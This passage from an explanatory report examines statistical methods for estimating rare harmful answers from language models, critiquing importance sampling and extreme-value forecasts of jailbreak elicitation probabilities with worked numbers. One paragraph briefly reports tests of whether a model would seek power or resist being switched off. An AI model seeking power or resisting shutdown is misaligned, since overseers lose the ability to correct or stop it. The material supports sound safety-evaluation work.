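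The estimate is correct on average over many repetitions, but a single study can be badly wrong. Suppose the original model has a second kind of harmful answer, which the unsafe version rarely gives:

| Kind of harmful answer | Probability, original | Probability, unsafe version |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.0001% | 50% |
| Second | 0.01% | 0.001% |

A study of 500 answers has a 99.5% chance of containing none of the second kind. Its estimate is then about one in a million, a hundred times too low, and nothing in the data reveals the error. About one study in 200 does contain such an answer, which counts as 10 and raises the estimate to 2%, 200 times too high. Blending in the original model ensures that the unsafe version can produce every answer the original can, but it may still be extremely unlikely to produce some of them.

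Importance sampling could provide a guarantee if the analyst knew enough about the unsafe version. For instance, if every harmful answer were at least 1,000 times as likely under the unsafe version as under the original model, the original model's probability of harm could not exceed 0.1%, because the unsafe version's probability of harm is at most 100%. But the analyst would have to establish this ratio for every harmful answer, including those that nobody has seen.

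The experiments also provide little evidence about the rarest harms. Angell and colleagues compared the method with ordinary sampling only on requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained at least one harmful answer, so the agreement between the two is evidence only for probabilities of roughly one in 10,000 and above. Ordinary sampling also supported the high estimates for the most dangerous rewordings, but there is no such check on an estimate like 5 × 10⁻¹². The method needs access to the model's weights, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial models, and it relies on an automated judge. The experiments covered only single questions to models that do not reason before answering.

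### Extrapolating from the most dangerous queries

Jones and colleagues account for differences between queries. For each query in a small test set, they measure the elicitation probability, the probability that the query produces the harmful behaviour. A query has such a probability even if its answer in the test is harmless. They then forecast the highest elicitation probability among the queries in a much larger deployment.

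The forecast uses extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three types of distribution, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare such scores are. They then extend this line to make the forecast. On the line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies ln p by the same factor.

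Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk to three quarters of its size. If it shrinks by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in queries, the forecast is 10⁻⁴·⁵ for 10,000 queries and 10⁻³·⁴, or about 0.04%, for 100,000. If the second measurement had been 10⁻⁵ instead, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 1.1%, so a tenfold change in one measurement changes the forecast by a factor of 26. Fitting ten points reduces this sensitivity, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the forecasts still depend on which queries happen to be in the test set.

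They tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the queries. The method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

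Small risks can also add up over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing harm, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues used 1,000 queries to forecast this combined risk for up to 500,000 queries, and their forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 20.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model but misses other wordings of the same information. A smaller test sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword, and its forecasts were off by only 0.17 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were also fairly accurate for multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being switched off.

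The method can help developers decide where to look for faults. Jones and colleagues used it to choose between a cheap and an expensive model for generating attacks within a fixed budget. They chose the better model 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the two differed by more than a factor of 100.

However, this forecasting method cannot support a safety guarantee, because its forecasts have no confidence intervals and it assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. In these experiments, a language model wrote all the queries. Angell and colleagues used their importance-sampling estimates to make similar predictions for unseen queries, and these were also accurate. But they divided the 7,725 rewordings at random, so nearly every request had versions in both the test set and the "unseen" set. Completely new requests would be harder to predict.

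Jones and colleagues argue that forecasts for billions of queries need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. But going from 1,000 test queries to 12 billion means extrapolating over seven orders of magnitude, and they tested about three. If one query in a million is of a kind that leads to harm 10% of the time, the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly include none of that kind. The ten highest scores would then contain no information about such queries, however well the line fitted those scores.
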